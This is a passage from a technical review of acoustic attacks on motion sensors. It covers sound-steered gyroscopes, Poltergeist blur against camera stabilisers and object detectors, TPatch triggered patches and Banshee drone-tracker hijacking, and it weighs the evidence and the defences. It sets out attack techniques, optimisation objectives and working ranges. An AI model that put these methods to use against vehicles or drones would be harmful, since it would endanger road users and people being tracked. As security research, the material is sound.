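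These results are strong evidence about the sensors but weaker evidence about attacks from across a room, because the external speaker hung only 10 cm above the chip and played at about 110 decibels. In the sensor tests, the researchers could also read the sensor's output while they adjusted the tone.

### The government alert and the manufacturers' replies

On 14 March 2017, the US government's cybersecurity team for industrial control systems published an alert about the findings. The updated version is CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), where MEMS stands for micro-electro-mechanical systems, chips with tiny moving parts. It warns that an attacker might disable a sensor or, in the worst case, gain some control over a device that acts on the sensor's readings without checking them, though the attacker would probably need to be close.

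The alert lists Bosch, STMicroelectronics, InvenSense and Analog Devices as having confirmed the design flaws, but not Murata, the fifth manufacturer. Its list of sensors that "may be affected" covers all 20 models in the study, including the three that had not responded to sound, so a listed sensor was not necessarily shown to be vulnerable.

InvenSense replied that each new generation of its sensors was less sensitive to vibration, and that designers of critical devices should deal with deliberate interference themselves. In an advisory the same month, Analog Devices attributed most of the effect to the circuit board, which bends in response to sound and shakes the chip. The bending grows with roughly the fourth power of the distance between mounting points, so halving that distance would cut the bending to about a sixteenth. The company suggested that poor mounting might explain the study's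 results, and said that its products already contained filters against fast signals.

Mounting affects a sensor's vulnerability but doesn't fully explain it. In the two phones that Trippel and colleagues tested, the chip's vulnerable frequency was almost the same as on a test board. It should have differed considerably if the board's own resonance were the main cause. However, those phones contained an InvenSense chip, so the comparison does not directly refute Analog Devices' account of its own sensors.

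### Steering gyroscopes

Wang and colleagues presented their work on gyroscopes later in 2017, at the Black Hat security conference. The direction of the false rotation depends on the phase of the sound relative to the drive signal, so an attacker can choose the direction by adjusting the tone. Wang and colleagues report that they turned the view in virtual-reality headsets and phones while the devices stayed still, made a self-balancing vehicle lose its balance and changed a commercial drone's flight. They showed these effects in videos but gave no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked. Their summary of the field lists long-range attacks as future work.

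Tu and colleagues dealt with the problem of drift. A device works out its heading by adding up its rate of turn over time. A false rotation that swings equally both ways adds up to nothing, so an attacker needs to make it lopsided. The researchers did this in two ways:

- In a "Side-Swing" attack, the sound is loud while the false rotation goes the desired way and quiet while it goes the other way. If the peak rate is A and the quiet half is silent, the average rate is A/π, or 32% of the peak.
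- In a "Switching" attack, the tone jumps between two frequencies, one just above a multiple of the sampling rate and one just below it. Each jump reverses the slow wave as it is about to turn the wrong way. The average rises to 2A/π, or 64% of the peak.

Both methods work without a perfectly constant offset. In about 25 seconds, Side-Swing made one motionless phone register a turn of 1,008 degrees, and Switching made another register 372 degrees. The average rotation rates were 15% and 58% of the peak rates, respectively, so Switching came much closer to its theoretical value. Side-Swing still produced the larger turn because the two phones had different peak rates.

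The operator still had to correct for drift. Over three hours, the best frequency for one phone varied within a band about 10 Hz wide. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the sampling rate. A change in the gyroscope's drive frequency could produce the same effect, and Jeong and colleagues note that the drive frequency also varies with temperature.

Of the 25 devices tested, 17 allowed control in a chosen direction, two allowed very limited control, four could only be disrupted and two did not respond. The 17 included all six phones, even one whose compact casing Son and colleagues had expected to protect it. Two camera stabilisers were also among the 17, although gravity readings gradually corrected the false tilt.

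In most of these tests, the attacker did not need access to the sensor's data, because the device's movement showed which way the false rotation was going. But for more than half of the 23 affected devices, any visible effect disappeared beyond 1.6 m, and to control a device the attacker had to be within about half or a third of the maximum distance. The self-balancing scooters had no riders and their wheels were off the ground during testing. A rider's movements could have countered the attack, and a moving target would have been harder to aim at. Ji and colleagues later used similar control methods in their attack on stabilised cameras.

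### Defences in the sensor

The simplest defence is to block the sound. Son and colleagues placed paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam barriers between a speaker and one gyroscope. The four materials performed about equally well, reducing the disturbance to 24%, 16% and 60% of its original size on the three axes. Tu and colleagues cite tests on seven gyroscopes in which 12 mm of fine metallic cloth readily removed 65% of the disturbance, and at best 90%. In Son and colleagues' simulation of the drone that crashed, 37% of the original disturbance was enough to swing every rotor command through its full range. A 65% reduction, which leaves 35%, would barely have prevented this, and a louder speaker could cancel the reduction. Insulation also takes up space and traps heat.

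Filtering before sampling can prevent aliasing by removing everything above half the sampling rate. Most of the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues analysed sampled fewer than 1,500 times a second, so their filters should have cut off below 750 Hz. Most resonated above 2,500 Hz, which in principle is far enough above the cut-off for a filter to block the resonant tone, although real filters weaken signals gradually around the cut-off. A digital filter after the converter comes too late, because sampling has already turned the tone into a low-frequency signal.

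Preventing output control also requires changing the amplifier, either by widening its range or by putting a filter in front of it. Trippel and colleagues recommended both kinds of hardware change but did not build a redesigned sensor to test them. Gyroscopes are harder to protect because multiplying by the drive signal can lower the false wave's frequency before it reaches the converter. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the wave then passes straight through the low-pass filter.

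Trippel and colleagues tested two changes to the sampling. Randomised sampling adds a random delay of up to one resonant cycle before each sample, so the samples fall at different points in the mass's vibration. Averaging several samples cancels most of the false signal. Out-of-phase sampling takes two samples half a resonant cycle apart and averages them. If the true acceleration is 1.0 and the sound adds 0.4 to the first sample, it subtracts 0.4 from the second, and the average is 1.0. Both methods weakened false square waves on two analogue accelerometers. Both need software that can control the timing of each sample, and neither removes an offset caused by a clipped amplifier.

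Jeong and colleagues found that randomising made drones easier to disrupt, because random delays spread the false signal across frequencies, as jitter does. Randomising can stop an attacker from steering a drone while making the drone easier to crash.

*Un-Rocking Drones* repairs sensor readings after sound has disturbed them. It trains a neural network on pairs of clean and disturbed signals, mostly from simulated flights, to reconstruct the clean signal from about one second of data. In simulation, the typical accelerometer error on one axis fell from 56.6 to 0.3 metres per second squared. With real sound and a motionless circuit board, the gyroscope error fell from 1.47 to 0.025 radians per second, but the accelerometer error fell only from 2.4 to 0.9 metres per second squared. On flight data, an error of 2 to 4 metres per second squared remained, far below the 35 that crashed the simulated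 drones. The sensor model behind the training data includes only a false oscillation, so these results do not cover the constant offset that a clipped amplifier produces.

Evidence on whether current chips have adopted such defences is indirect. In their 2017 statements, the manufacturers mentioned filtering and lower sensitivity to vibration, but not randomised sampling. The six sensor models that Jeong and colleagues measured still produced large false rotations. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) found that sound could still move the built-in camera gimbals of two commercial drone models. At least some products therefore remain vulnerable, though a few tests cannot show what share of new sensors are vulnerable.

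## The 2021 Poltergeist attack: sound, image stabilisers and blurred pictures

By 2018, researchers could use sound to make a motionless phone register turns and accelerations. Ji and colleagues wanted to know how such false readings would affect a camera that uses motion readings to steady its picture. In their attack, Poltergeist, sound produces a false motion reading. The stabiliser then corrects for motion that isn't there, which blurs the picture during the exposure and causes the object detector to make a mistake.

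For the sound, the team used output biasing, which Trippel and colleagues had developed for accelerometers in 2017. The team's own contributions were formulas that predict the blur from the false reading, a way to search for readings that produce a useful blur, and tests of both.

A moving car also shakes the camera, so the sensor's output is the sum of the real motion, the false motion and any effect of ordinary noise. The stabiliser cancels the real motion as usual, so only the other two blur the picture. Ji and colleagues played white noise, speech and other tones at a phone as loudly as the attack sound, and none of them noticeably changed the sensor's reading.

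### How a false reading becomes blur

The blur model assumes that the stabiliser responds to a false motion with an exactly equal and opposite movement. It uses four sensor readings: acceleration sideways, acceleration up or down, acceleration towards or away from the scene, and roll, which is rotation about the axis of the lens. These produce three kinds of blur:

| Blur | False reading | How far a pixel moves during the exposure |
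|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sideways or vertical acceleration a | faT²/(2u), the same for every pixel |
| Radial | Acceleration a towards or away from the scene | raT²/(2u), towards or away from the centre |
| Rotational | Roll at a rate ω | rωT, along an arc around the centre |

Here T is the exposure time, f is the focal length, u is the distance to the scene and r is the pixel's distance from the centre of the picture. A camera that starts from rest with constant acceleration a moves aT²/2 during the exposure. If it moves sideways by d, a point at distance u smears by fd/u, which gives the linear formula. If it moves closer to the scene by d, the picture grows by a fraction of about d/u, which gives the radial formula.

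Suppose the gyroscope outputs a false roll rate of 0.5 radians per second, the value Ji and colleagues aimed for when measuring the range of their attack. Over an exposure of 1/30 of a second, the picture turns by 0.5/30 = 0.0167 radians, or about one degree. Whatever the distance to the scene, a pixel 500 pixels from the centre moves about 8 pixels, while one 50 pixels from the centre moves less than one.

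Now suppose the accelerometer falsely reads 1 metre per second squared, with the same exposure, a lens of 4 mm focal length and a scene 10 m away. The stabiliser corrects for a slide of 0.56 mm, which shifts the image by 0.22 micrometres, or about a tenth of a pixel if the pixels are 2 micrometres wide. The radial formula gives 0.03 of a pixel at 500 pixels from the centre. Matching the 8-pixel smear from the gyroscope would take a false sideways reading of about 72 metres per second squared, more than seven times gravity.

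On a road, where most objects are many metres away, false rotation should therefore matter far more than false acceleration. This casts doubt on some of the sample pictures from Ji and colleagues, which show a linear blur of 15 pixels, a radial blur that moves each pixel by a tenth of its distance from the centre, and a rotation of 3 degrees. With the lens, distance and exposure above, these would require false readings of about 135 metres per second squared, 1,800 metres per second squared and 1.6 radians per second respectively. Phone accelerometers typically report at most about 160 metres per second squared, so the radial example could not be produced under these conditions. A closer scene or a longer exposure would make the linear and radial blurs easier to produce.

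The formulas also assume that the camera starts each exposure at rest. A stabiliser that added up a false acceleration of 1 metre per second squared for one second would calculate a camera speed of 1 metre per second. It would then shift the picture by about 7 pixels in the next 1/30 of a second. Designers usually filter out such slow drift, because small sensor errors would otherwise soon push the lens to the end of its travel. How much blur a false acceleration causes thus depends on details of the stabiliser that the model leaves out.

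Ji and colleagues also exclude pitch (tilting up or down) and yaw (turning left or right), because simulating them requires parts of the scene outside the original picture. This omission may matter more, because pitch and yaw blur a distant scene most. At 0.5 radians per second, with the same lens and exposure, either would smear the whole picture by about 33 pixels, including the centre. Optical stabilisers that shift the lens mainly correct pitch and yaw. They cannot correct roll, because a lens is symmetrical about its axis and shifting it doesn't rotate the picture. Roll blur requires an image sensor or a whole camera that can turn.

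The amount of blur also depends on exposure time. At 30 frames a second, no exposure can last longer than 1/30 of a second, so the 8 pixels in the roll example are an upper limit. In bright sunlight, a camera may expose each frame for only 1/1,000 of a second. The same false roll then moves a point 500 pixels from the centre by a quarter of a pixel, which would hardly affect a detector.

### Averaging the pixels

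While the picture moves, each cell of the image sensor collects light from a series of points in the scene. The blurred picture B is therefore an average of shifted copies of the sharp picture X:

B(x, y) = (1/T) ∫ X(x + Δx(t), y + Δy(t)) dt

The integral runs over the exposure time T, and Δx(t) and Δy(t) are the shifts at time t from all the blurs combined. A computer approximates the integral by averaging a finite number of shifted copies of the image.

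Take a dark post two pixels wide, with a brightness of 40, against a sky with a brightness of 200. If the picture slides sideways by one pixel at a time over eight positions, a pixel near the post averages two dark values and six bright ones:

(2 × 40 + 6 × 200)/8 = 160

The difference in brightness between the post and the sky drops from 160 to 40. A dark lorry 200 pixels wide keeps its brightness except near its edges, where the sharp boundary becomes gradual. Blur of a given length therefore degrades small and distant objects most. It can also merge neighbouring patches into new outlines, which may be why a detector reports a person or a car on an empty stretch of road.

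Ji and colleagues' calculation spreads the copies evenly along the path, as if the picture moved at a steady speed. For roll, this cannot describe a long attack, because five seconds at 0.5 radians per second adds up to 143 degrees, further than any optical stabiliser can turn the image. The movement has to reverse, or the stabiliser has to return to its centre from time to time.

Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, a study of attacks on object-tracking software, therefore instead simulate a camera that swings back and forth in a sine wave. The picture slows down at each end of its path, so more light collects there. If a full swing fits into one exposure, the picture spends 41% of the time in the outermost tenth at either end of its path, compared with 20% at a steady speed. The result looks more like a double edge than an even smear. Bouzidi and colleagues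 keep the simulation's settings within ranges that earlier studies had calibrated on real cameras.

### Searching for a useful blur

The blur model lets an attacker test false readings on a computer before playing any sound. Ji and colleagues score each attempt and look for the lowest score. The score combines the detector's output with ‖δ‖, the size of the change to the picture, so a weak blur scores lower than a strong one if both work.

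To hide an object, the search minimises

w₁ · S_box · S_label + w₂ · ‖δ‖

S_box is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, S_label is its confidence in the label, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance between success and strength. The detector reports an object only if the product of the two confidences exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports an object when both confidences are 0.9 (product 0.81), but not when blur lowers both to 0.7 (product 0.49).

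To create an object, the search looks for a high product for the chosen label in a new place:

−w₃ · S_box · S_label / (sum of overlaps with existing boxes) + w₄ · ‖δ‖

The minus sign turns a high confidence into a low score. Dividing by the overlaps favours empty parts of the picture. A false "person" with a product of 0.6 and a total overlap of 0.1 contributes −6, but one that mostly covers a real car, with an overlap of 0.8, contributes only −0.75. (With no overlap at all, the formula divides by zero, so working software presumably adds a small constant.)

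Altering reverses the role of the overlap:

−w₅ · overlap · S_box · S_label + w₆ · ‖δ‖

This time the new box should be where the old one was, so that the detector labels the car as a "bus" instead of detecting a separate "bus" beside it.

In all three cases, the search must keep the false acceleration and rotation within the limits of what sound can produce. Ji and colleagues give no values for these limits.

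The attacker sees only the detector's output, so they cannot calculate how the score changes with each reading. Trying every combination would be slow, because 20 values for each of the four readings give 160,000 combinations, and the computer must blur a picture and run the detector on it for each one.

Bayesian optimisation is designed for such cases. It begins with a few trials and fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results. The model predicts a score for every untried combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A selection rule then picks the next trial, favouring combinations with good predicted scores or high uncertainty. Suppose higher scores are better, and one combination has a predicted score of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, while another has a predicted score of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.30. A rule that adds the two numbers picks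 the second, because 0.80 is more than 0.65. After each trial, the software updates the model.

The method works best with few variables. Sound gives the attacker only four here, which keeps the search manageable.

### The simulations

Ji and colleagues first simulated the attack, without sound or a camera. They picked 200 random pictures from each of two public collections of driving scenes, BDD100K and KITTI, and blurred them with their model. They then ran five detectors on the blurred pictures: three versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN, and the detector from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The objects of interest were people, cars, trucks, buses, traffic lights and stop signs, although Apollo's detector doesn't recognise the last two.

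Hiding worked every time, for every kind of object and every detector. For the other two attacks, success depended on how particular the attacker was about the result. These are the average success rates over both collections:

| Attack | Any label | Any label that suits the attacker | One chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating, four academic detectors | 90% | 88% | 32% |
| Creating, Apollo | 94% | not tested | 43% |
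| Altering, four academic detectors | 98% | 95% | 28% |
| Altering, Apollo | 70% | not tested | 17% |

The headline figures, 87.9% for creating and 95.1% for altering, come from the middle column and cover only the four academic detectors. For creating, "suits the attacker" means any of the six kinds of object appears. For altering, it means an object on the list turns into something off the list, such as a car into a bird, or the reverse. Ji and colleagues argue that this is the practical measure, because a car might brake for a false person just as it would for a false bus. Apollo had no traffic lights or stop signs to create, and those were among the hardest objects to create on the other detectors, so its higher score for creating a chosen label doesn't mean its detector is weaker.

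A false "car" was usually the easiest object to create, with success rates from 57.5% to 90.5% across the academic detectors and picture collections. The rates for a false stop sign ranged from 0.5% to 16.5% and averaged about 4%. In *There are ghosts in your machine*, a Northeastern University news article about the work, co-author Kevin Fu gives the example of a driverless car that suddenly stops in traffic because it sees a stop sign that isn't there. False stop signs did occur in the simulations, but they were among the least likely results. Many of the most successful attacks that changed an object's label to a chosen one turned one vehicle into another, such as a truck into a car, and a driverless car might react to both in much the same way.

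The perfect score for hiding is weak evidence that the search works, because enough blur will make any object unrecognisable. The result depends on how much blur the search could use, and Ji and colleagues don't state the limits. They also don't report how often random blur of the same strength would hide an object, so readers can't tell how much the search contributed. The scores for creating and altering a chosen object are better evidence, because more blur doesn't automatically help with those.

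The team also compared different streets, weather, times of day and image resolutions, using Faster R-CNN and the BDD100K pictures. The success rates barely changed, except that creating and altering attacks worked slightly less often at night. The researchers suggest that dark pictures vary too little in colour to form new shapes. The test varied only the pictures, so it did not measure how the longer exposures that cameras use in the dark would affect the blur from a given sound.

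### The test in a moving car

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues mounted a Samsung phone with optical and electronic stabilisation in a car and drove it through a city at an average of 20 to 30 km/h. A speaker inside the car pointed at the phone from about 10 cm away. For each attack, they took a clear picture of the scene, sent it to a computer that calculated the false readings, and then played the matching sound. Once the sound was stable, they recorded five seconds of video, or 150 frames. Three attacks in four places gave 12 clips and 1,800 frames, which they later ran through Faster R-CNN. The success rate is the share of frames in which the attack worked:

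| Place | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | person, 98.1% | truck, 17.1% | car to bus, 81.4% |
| City crossroad | car, 100% | bus, 75.7% | car to boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | car, 100% | truck, 43.9% | traffic light to person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | car, 95.2% | person, 37.9% | car to person, 21.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

The researchers calculated the false readings from a single picture, but the view could change considerably during the clip, since a car at 20 to 30 km/h covers 28 to 42 m in five seconds. Hiding an object can still work because most strong blurs are enough to hide it. A false truck depends on how particular edges and patches of colour blur together, so it can vanish when the view changes. In their conference talk, Ji and colleagues said that attacks that create or alter objects work well only in particular environments.

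The 1,800 frames are much weaker evidence than 1,800 independent trials would be. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, with the same sound playing, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the 600 frames from the creating attacks were independent, the margin of error on the 43.7% average would be about 4 percentage points. Treating each clip as a single observation gives a margin of about 39 points. For altering, the margin is about 49 points, so the true average could be almost anything. These margins are rough, because four clips are very few and each had a different goal. The four hiding results, however, are consistent with one another.

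The hiding results also lack a baseline, because Ji and colleagues do not report how often Faster R-CNN missed the same person or cars without the sound. Detectors sometimes miss objects in clear pictures, so the attack's own effect could be smaller than the reported rates, although ordinary misses alone are unlikely to explain rates above 95%.

A success rate per frame is also weak evidence of what a car would do. In the clip with the hidden person, the detector still detected the person in about three of the 150 frames. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame might need only those few detections to keep track of someone. The false truck in the city lane appeared in about 26 frames. If those frames were consecutive, the truck would be visible for almost a second, but if they were scattered, tracking software might dismiss them as errors. The published rates don't distinguish between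 these cases. Ji and colleagues list attacks that last over many frames as future work.

It is also unclear how well the real blur matched the designed one. The researchers show one scene in which the simulated and real blurs look alike and both make the detector detect a bench that isn't there. They conclude that the simulations are representative, but one pair of pictures is weak evidence for that.

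### Range and real vehicles

In a separate test, Ji and colleagues measured how much speaker power was needed at different distances from the phone to produce a gyroscope reading of 0.5 radians per second. The power rose with distance, and 10 watts was enough at 1.1 m. This extended the range for disturbing the sensor, but they did not repeat the detection tests at that distance. They suggest that an attacker could place a speaker at the roadside, attach one to the vehicle or take over one already on board. The car experiment resembles an attack with an attached speaker. A roadside attack would have to work from much further away and follow a moving target.

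Two surveys of attacks on driverless vehicles, both with titles beginning "SoK" (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), rate the threat as small for this reason. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, applied a cybersecurity standard from the car industry to published attacks on cameras. They gave Poltergeist the lowest of five risk levels, citing its moderate impact, its need for special equipment and some knowledge of the system, and its range of less than 10 cm. That range fits the test in the moving car but not the measurement at 1.1 m. Even a range of about a metre would rule out most attacks from the roadside.

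Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers, similarly conclude that acoustic attacks in general need a speaker close to the sensor and precisely aimed at it, and that their success depends on background noise, shielding and how the sensor is mounted. In their analysis, blurred pictures lead to a false detection in the car only if the camera outweighs the other sensors. They found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against systems that combine several kinds of sensor.

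In the Poltergeist experiment, the detector ran on recorded video and the phone did not control the car, so nobody observed a vehicle brake, swerve or fail to stop. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack the built-in cameras of a real driverless vehicle, and write that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". An attack of this kind requires a stabiliser that relies on an inertial sensor, a sensor that responds to sound, and software that acts on the resulting picture. The phone in the experiment had the first two. Whether a given car has all three depends on its cameras and software, and Fu told Northeastern University that the consequences depend on the vehicle's software.

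In *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2024), Cheng, Ji and colleagues extended their work to software that finds lane markings. They tested the same five object detectors and two lane detectors, UFLD and LaneAF, and report that the attack was effective against all seven. Lane markings are thin, bright stripes, so a smear across them should fade them, like the dark post in the earlier example. A smear along a stripe would hardly change it, so the direction of the blur should matter even more for lanes than for most objects.

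### Defences against acoustic blur

The 2021 study proposes defences at every stage of the attack but tests none of them. The researchers suggest protecting the sensor with sound insulation and better filters, following earlier work on accelerometers and gyroscopes. They also suggest using a microphone to detect an attack and raise an alarm. Since ordinary noise barely affected the phone's sensor, the alarm could respond mainly to sound near the sensor's resonant frequency. The microphone would have to pick up ultrasound. An alarm wouldn't repair the picture, so the vehicle would still need a safe way to continue without its camera.

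Another proposal is to sharpen the picture before it reaches the detector, either with a second, purely digital stabiliser or with a neural network trained to remove blur. Neither would rely on the inertial sensor, so sound could not disrupt them directly. But blurring averages pixels together, which destroys information. In the earlier example, software would have to amplify the remaining contrast fourfold to restore the post, and it would amplify the image noise too. Some patterns disappear altogether. If stripes repeat every eight pixels, a steady smear over eight pixels turns them into uniform grey. A network can then only guess what was there, and a wrong guess could create a false object. Ji and colleagues warn that this kind of processing may make detection slower and less accurate.

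Changes to the detector also involve compromises. One suggestion is to raise the confidence threshold for reporting an object. This makes it harder to create false objects but easier to hide real ones, a poor trade-off for a car that must not miss pedestrians. Adversarial training on blurred pictures could help the detector use whatever detail is left, but Ji and colleagues caution that it may reduce accuracy on other pictures. The choice of blurs also matters, because a detector trained only on even smears may not cope with the double edges that an oscillating stabiliser produces.

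Sensor fusion, which combines the camera with radar or lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light), avoids some of these problems. Camera blur doesn't affect the other sensors, so a lidar could still detect a car that the camera misses. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmark results in which fusion made vehicles more robust against attacks on a single sensor, though other work has found ways to circumvent fusion. The benchmark results are not specific to acoustic blur. Fusion also helps less when only the camera can supply the information, such as whether a traffic light is red.

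A vehicle can also check the inertial sensor against the picture. Software can estimate the camera's motion from how the scene shifts between frames (visual odometry). In a well-stabilised camera, a real shake leaves the picture almost still, while a false reading makes it move, so picture movement that follows the sensor's reading is a warning sign. Li and colleagues, who attacked drone gimbals in *Banshee*, propose a version of this check that needs no new hardware. They write that the two estimates of motion agree in normal use and diverge under attack.

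The same study is the only one of these to report a result for a camera-side countermeasure. Limiting how fast the gimbal could turn made the attack succeed less often. This result may not carry over to Poltergeist, because a gimbal turns the whole camera and can point it away from the target, whereas a phone's stabiliser moves a lens by a fraction of a millimetre. Li and colleagues doubt that digital stabilisation would stop their attack, because the gimbal moves the picture much further than ordinary blur does. They also think neural networks that clean up the sensor signal are too slow to control a gimbal in real time.

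## Acoustic attacks since 2023: triggered patches, drone tracking and ordinary webcams

In the 2021 Poltergeist experiments, blur easily hid objects but seldom made a detector report an object of the attacker's choice, because the blur had to form that object from the edges and colours already in the scene. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024; first presented in August 2023) solved this by adding a printed patch to the scene. A detector ignores the patch in a sharp picture but misreads it when the picture has one particular blur, which the attacker produces with sound.

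A triggered patch is also harder to discover than an ordinary one, because it affects only the car that the attacker targets with sound. An ordinary patch affects every passing car, so a test car equipped with defences might find it.

### A patch that waits for blur

To design the patch, a computer simulates two kinds of picture. One has the intended blur, and the other is sharp or has a different blur, such as a bumpy road might cause. The computer then adjusts the patch to minimise

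E[L_pos + λL_neg] + αL_TV + βL_content

E is the average over many scenes, patch positions and random changes in size, angle and colour. L_pos penalises a patch that fails when the blur is present, and L_neg penalises one that has an effect without the blur. L_TV smooths the pattern so that it survives printing, and L_content makes it resemble an ordinary image, such as a cartoon character. The Greek letters are weights that balance these terms.

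Suppose the patch should create a false stop sign, and p is the detector's confidence that it sees one there. Leaving out a term for the position of the box, the two penalties are

L_pos = −log p (with the blur) and L_neg = −log(1 − p) (without it)

A patch that scores 0.9 when blurred and 0.1 when sharp has two penalties of 0.11 each. A patch that scores 0.9 in both cases has an L_neg of 2.3, so the optimisation rejects it. When the goal is to hide a real object, the two formulas are swapped.

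Ji and colleagues had searched for the best blur and then tried to produce it with sound. This doesn't always work, because a tone can disturb two axes of a gyroscope at once. Zhu and colleagues instead measured the blur from a tone that was easy to play, then designed a patch for that blur.

In simulation, an attempt counted as a success only if the patch worked with the blur and changed nothing without it. Averaged over three detectors, the patches hid objects in 88.4% of attempts and caused false detections of objects in 91.9%. On eight classifiers, they changed the label as intended in 85.7% of attempts. Results varied widely between objects. On one classifier, the success rate was above 99% for "traffic light" and 0.04% for "trolleybus".

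Accidental blur rarely activated a patch, with a false-trigger rate averaging 1% across blurs of various lengths and directions. Blur from driving forwards did not activate the patch at 40 to 60 km/h, but blur equivalent to 200 to 300 km/h did so in 5.2% of pictures.

These figures assume that the attacker knows the detector. Patches made for one version of YOLO still succeeded against another 86% of the time on average. Between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, whose designs differ more, the average was 49%.

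### The patch on a closed road

For the physical tests, Zhu and colleagues fixed a phone to the front of a small self-driving vehicle, drove it towards a patch at 5 km/h on closed roads, and ran the detectors on the video afterwards. Each clip had about 300 frames, and the score is the success rate in the best 150 consecutive frames (five seconds). When the attacker knew the detector, the scores averaged 100% for hiding a stop sign and 86.4% for creating one. On other detectors, the averages were 98.3% and 64.2%.

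Counting only the best five seconds inflates the success rate, because an attack that failed throughout the first half of the approach and worked throughout the second would score 100%. The 86.4% is also an average over only three patches, which scored 64%, 95% and 100%.

However, the tests include two controls that the 2021 car experiment lacked, and these show that the effect comes from combining the patch with the sound. In drives at several speeds with the patch but no sound, the score averaged 0.6% for hiding and 1.1% for creating. With sound but no patch, blur hid the stop sign in only 3.3% of frames.

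That 3.3% is far below the 98.3% of frames in which blur alone hid people and cars in 2021. A stop sign is a bold shape, the vehicle drove right up to it, and nobody had chosen this blur to hide it. The 2021 result evidently does not apply to every object and blur.

Most of the tests used a sound source beside the phone, but the team also tried playing the sound from a following car about 1 m away and from a speaker array at the roadside. From the roadside, the false sign appeared in 98% of the best 50 frames at 5 m, 74% at 6 m and 48% at 7 m. Hiding worked in 100% at 6 m and 70% at 7 m. Kühr and colleagues had based their low risk rating for Poltergeist partly on a range of less than 10 cm, so these results weaken that argument.

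Zhu and colleagues don't show that the attack would work in normal traffic. They acknowledge that the long-range equipment is noticeable, and for safety they drove no faster than 15 km/h. A car doing 50 km/h would be within 6 m of a roadside speaker for less than 0.9 seconds, or about 26 frames. The Doppler effect would also change the pitch reaching the car by about 4%, a large error for an attack that depends on precise tuning.

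Simple filters, such as JPEG compression and added noise, weakened the attack only at strengths that also made the detector less accurate. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking the camera against lidar or a detailed map, but did not test either. A map of real traffic signs should help more than lidar, because lidar would detect a real board where the supposed sign is. The vehicle did not act on the detector's output, so the tests do not show whether a car would brake.

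### How a drone's tracker loses its target

A detector processes each frame separately, but a drone following someone must also track them by identifying the same person from one frame to the next. *Banshee*, presented by Li and colleagues at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, attacks this tracking. It uses sound to make the drone's gimbal turn the camera, so that the tracker switches to a different person.

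Motion-based trackers such as SORT run a detector on every frame. They use the target's recent movement to predict where its box will be next, then pick the detected box that best matches the prediction. This works because people move only a little in the thirtieth of a second between frames.

A sudden camera movement breaks that assumption. In Li and colleagues' simulations, one gimbal could turn at up to 2.35 radians per second, which shifts the view by about 1.2 m per frame for people 15 m away. Suppose a drone is following Anna, and Ben is standing 1.5 m to her right. If the camera suddenly swings right, Anna appears 1.2 m from her predicted position and Ben only 0.3 m from it, so the tracker mistakes Ben for Anna.

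Other trackers store an image of the target and look for the most similar patch in the new frame. To save time and avoid matching the wrong object, they search only near the target's last position, and some give lower scores to candidates far from the centre of that area. After a sudden swing, Anna may be at the edge of the search area or outside it, with Ben near the middle.

A steady tone makes the gimbal swing back and forth, so the tracker might find Anna again on the return swing. Li and colleagues prevent this by shifting the tone's phase by half a cycle whenever the gimbal starts to turn the wrong way, which reverses the false rotation. In 100 bench trials, the gimbal consistently turned in the chosen direction.

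### Profiling and planning

The attack has an offline and an online stage. In the offline stage, the attacker plays tones at a gimbal identical to the target's and measures how it moves. Li and colleagues found that one gimbal's motion rose almost exactly in proportion to the signal's strength. One axis was far more sensitive than the other two, and the response hardly depended on where the camera was pointing. The conference's reviewers said it was unclear whether other gimbals also have one especially sensitive axis.

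In the online stage, the attacker has to steer the gimbal without seeing the drone's video. The attacker's own sensors measure the positions of the drone and both people, and software calculates where the people should appear in the drone's picture. A surrogate tracker runs on this reconstructed view. Four times a second, the software looks for the rotation speed ω that solves

min_ω E[Σ dist(Box_track, Box_false)], with ω no greater than ω_max

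Box_track is the surrogate tracker's box, Box_false is the box around the wrong person, and the sum covers the frames until the next plan. The limit ω_max comes from the offline measurements. E averages over several guesses about how everyone will move, much as patch designers average over many viewing angles. The attack switched targets less often without this averaging, or without any planning.

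### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues tested five trackers and two gimbals in a flight simulator, with 108 trials for each tracker-gimbal combination. Half of the trials involved pedestrians and half vehicles. A switch counted only if the tracker stayed on the wrong target for at least ten frames and until the end of the trial. The attack switched the target in 75.0% of trials and made the tracker lose both targets in another 18.6%, for a headline figure of 93.6%.

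The results without an attack matter too. In this table, the last two columns are averages over both gimbals:

| Tracker | Switched or lost, no attack | Switched or lost, gusty wind | Switched, attack | Switched or lost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 24% | 75% | 57% | 95% |
| UCMCTrack | 0% | 6% | 65% | 90% |
| KCF | 0% | 18% | 71% | 91% |
| SiamRPN | 0% | 0% | 87% | 91% |
| DaSiamRPN | 0% | 0% | 95% | 99% |

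Even without the attack, SORT failed in a quarter of calm flights and three quarters of windy ones, so its 95% failure rate under attack is weak evidence of the sound's effect. The attack made a large difference for the other trackers. Switches are better evidence than losses, because wind alone caused no switches in SORT and a switch rate of at most 18% in any tracker.

The more advanced trackers were no more resistant to the attack. UCMCTrack compensates for camera movement but switched more often than SORT. DaSiamRPN is designed not to confuse similar objects, yet it had the highest switch rate. Li and colleagues think this is because a tracker that is good at recognising people locks on to the wrong person instead of losing both. The tracker's confidence stayed about the same after a switch, so an operator watching only that number would see nothing unusual.

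Switching happened less often at higher altitudes, where people look smaller and trackers tend to lose them instead. It was also less common when the surrogate was a different type from the drone's tracker, for example motion-based instead of appearance-based.

### Results with a real drone

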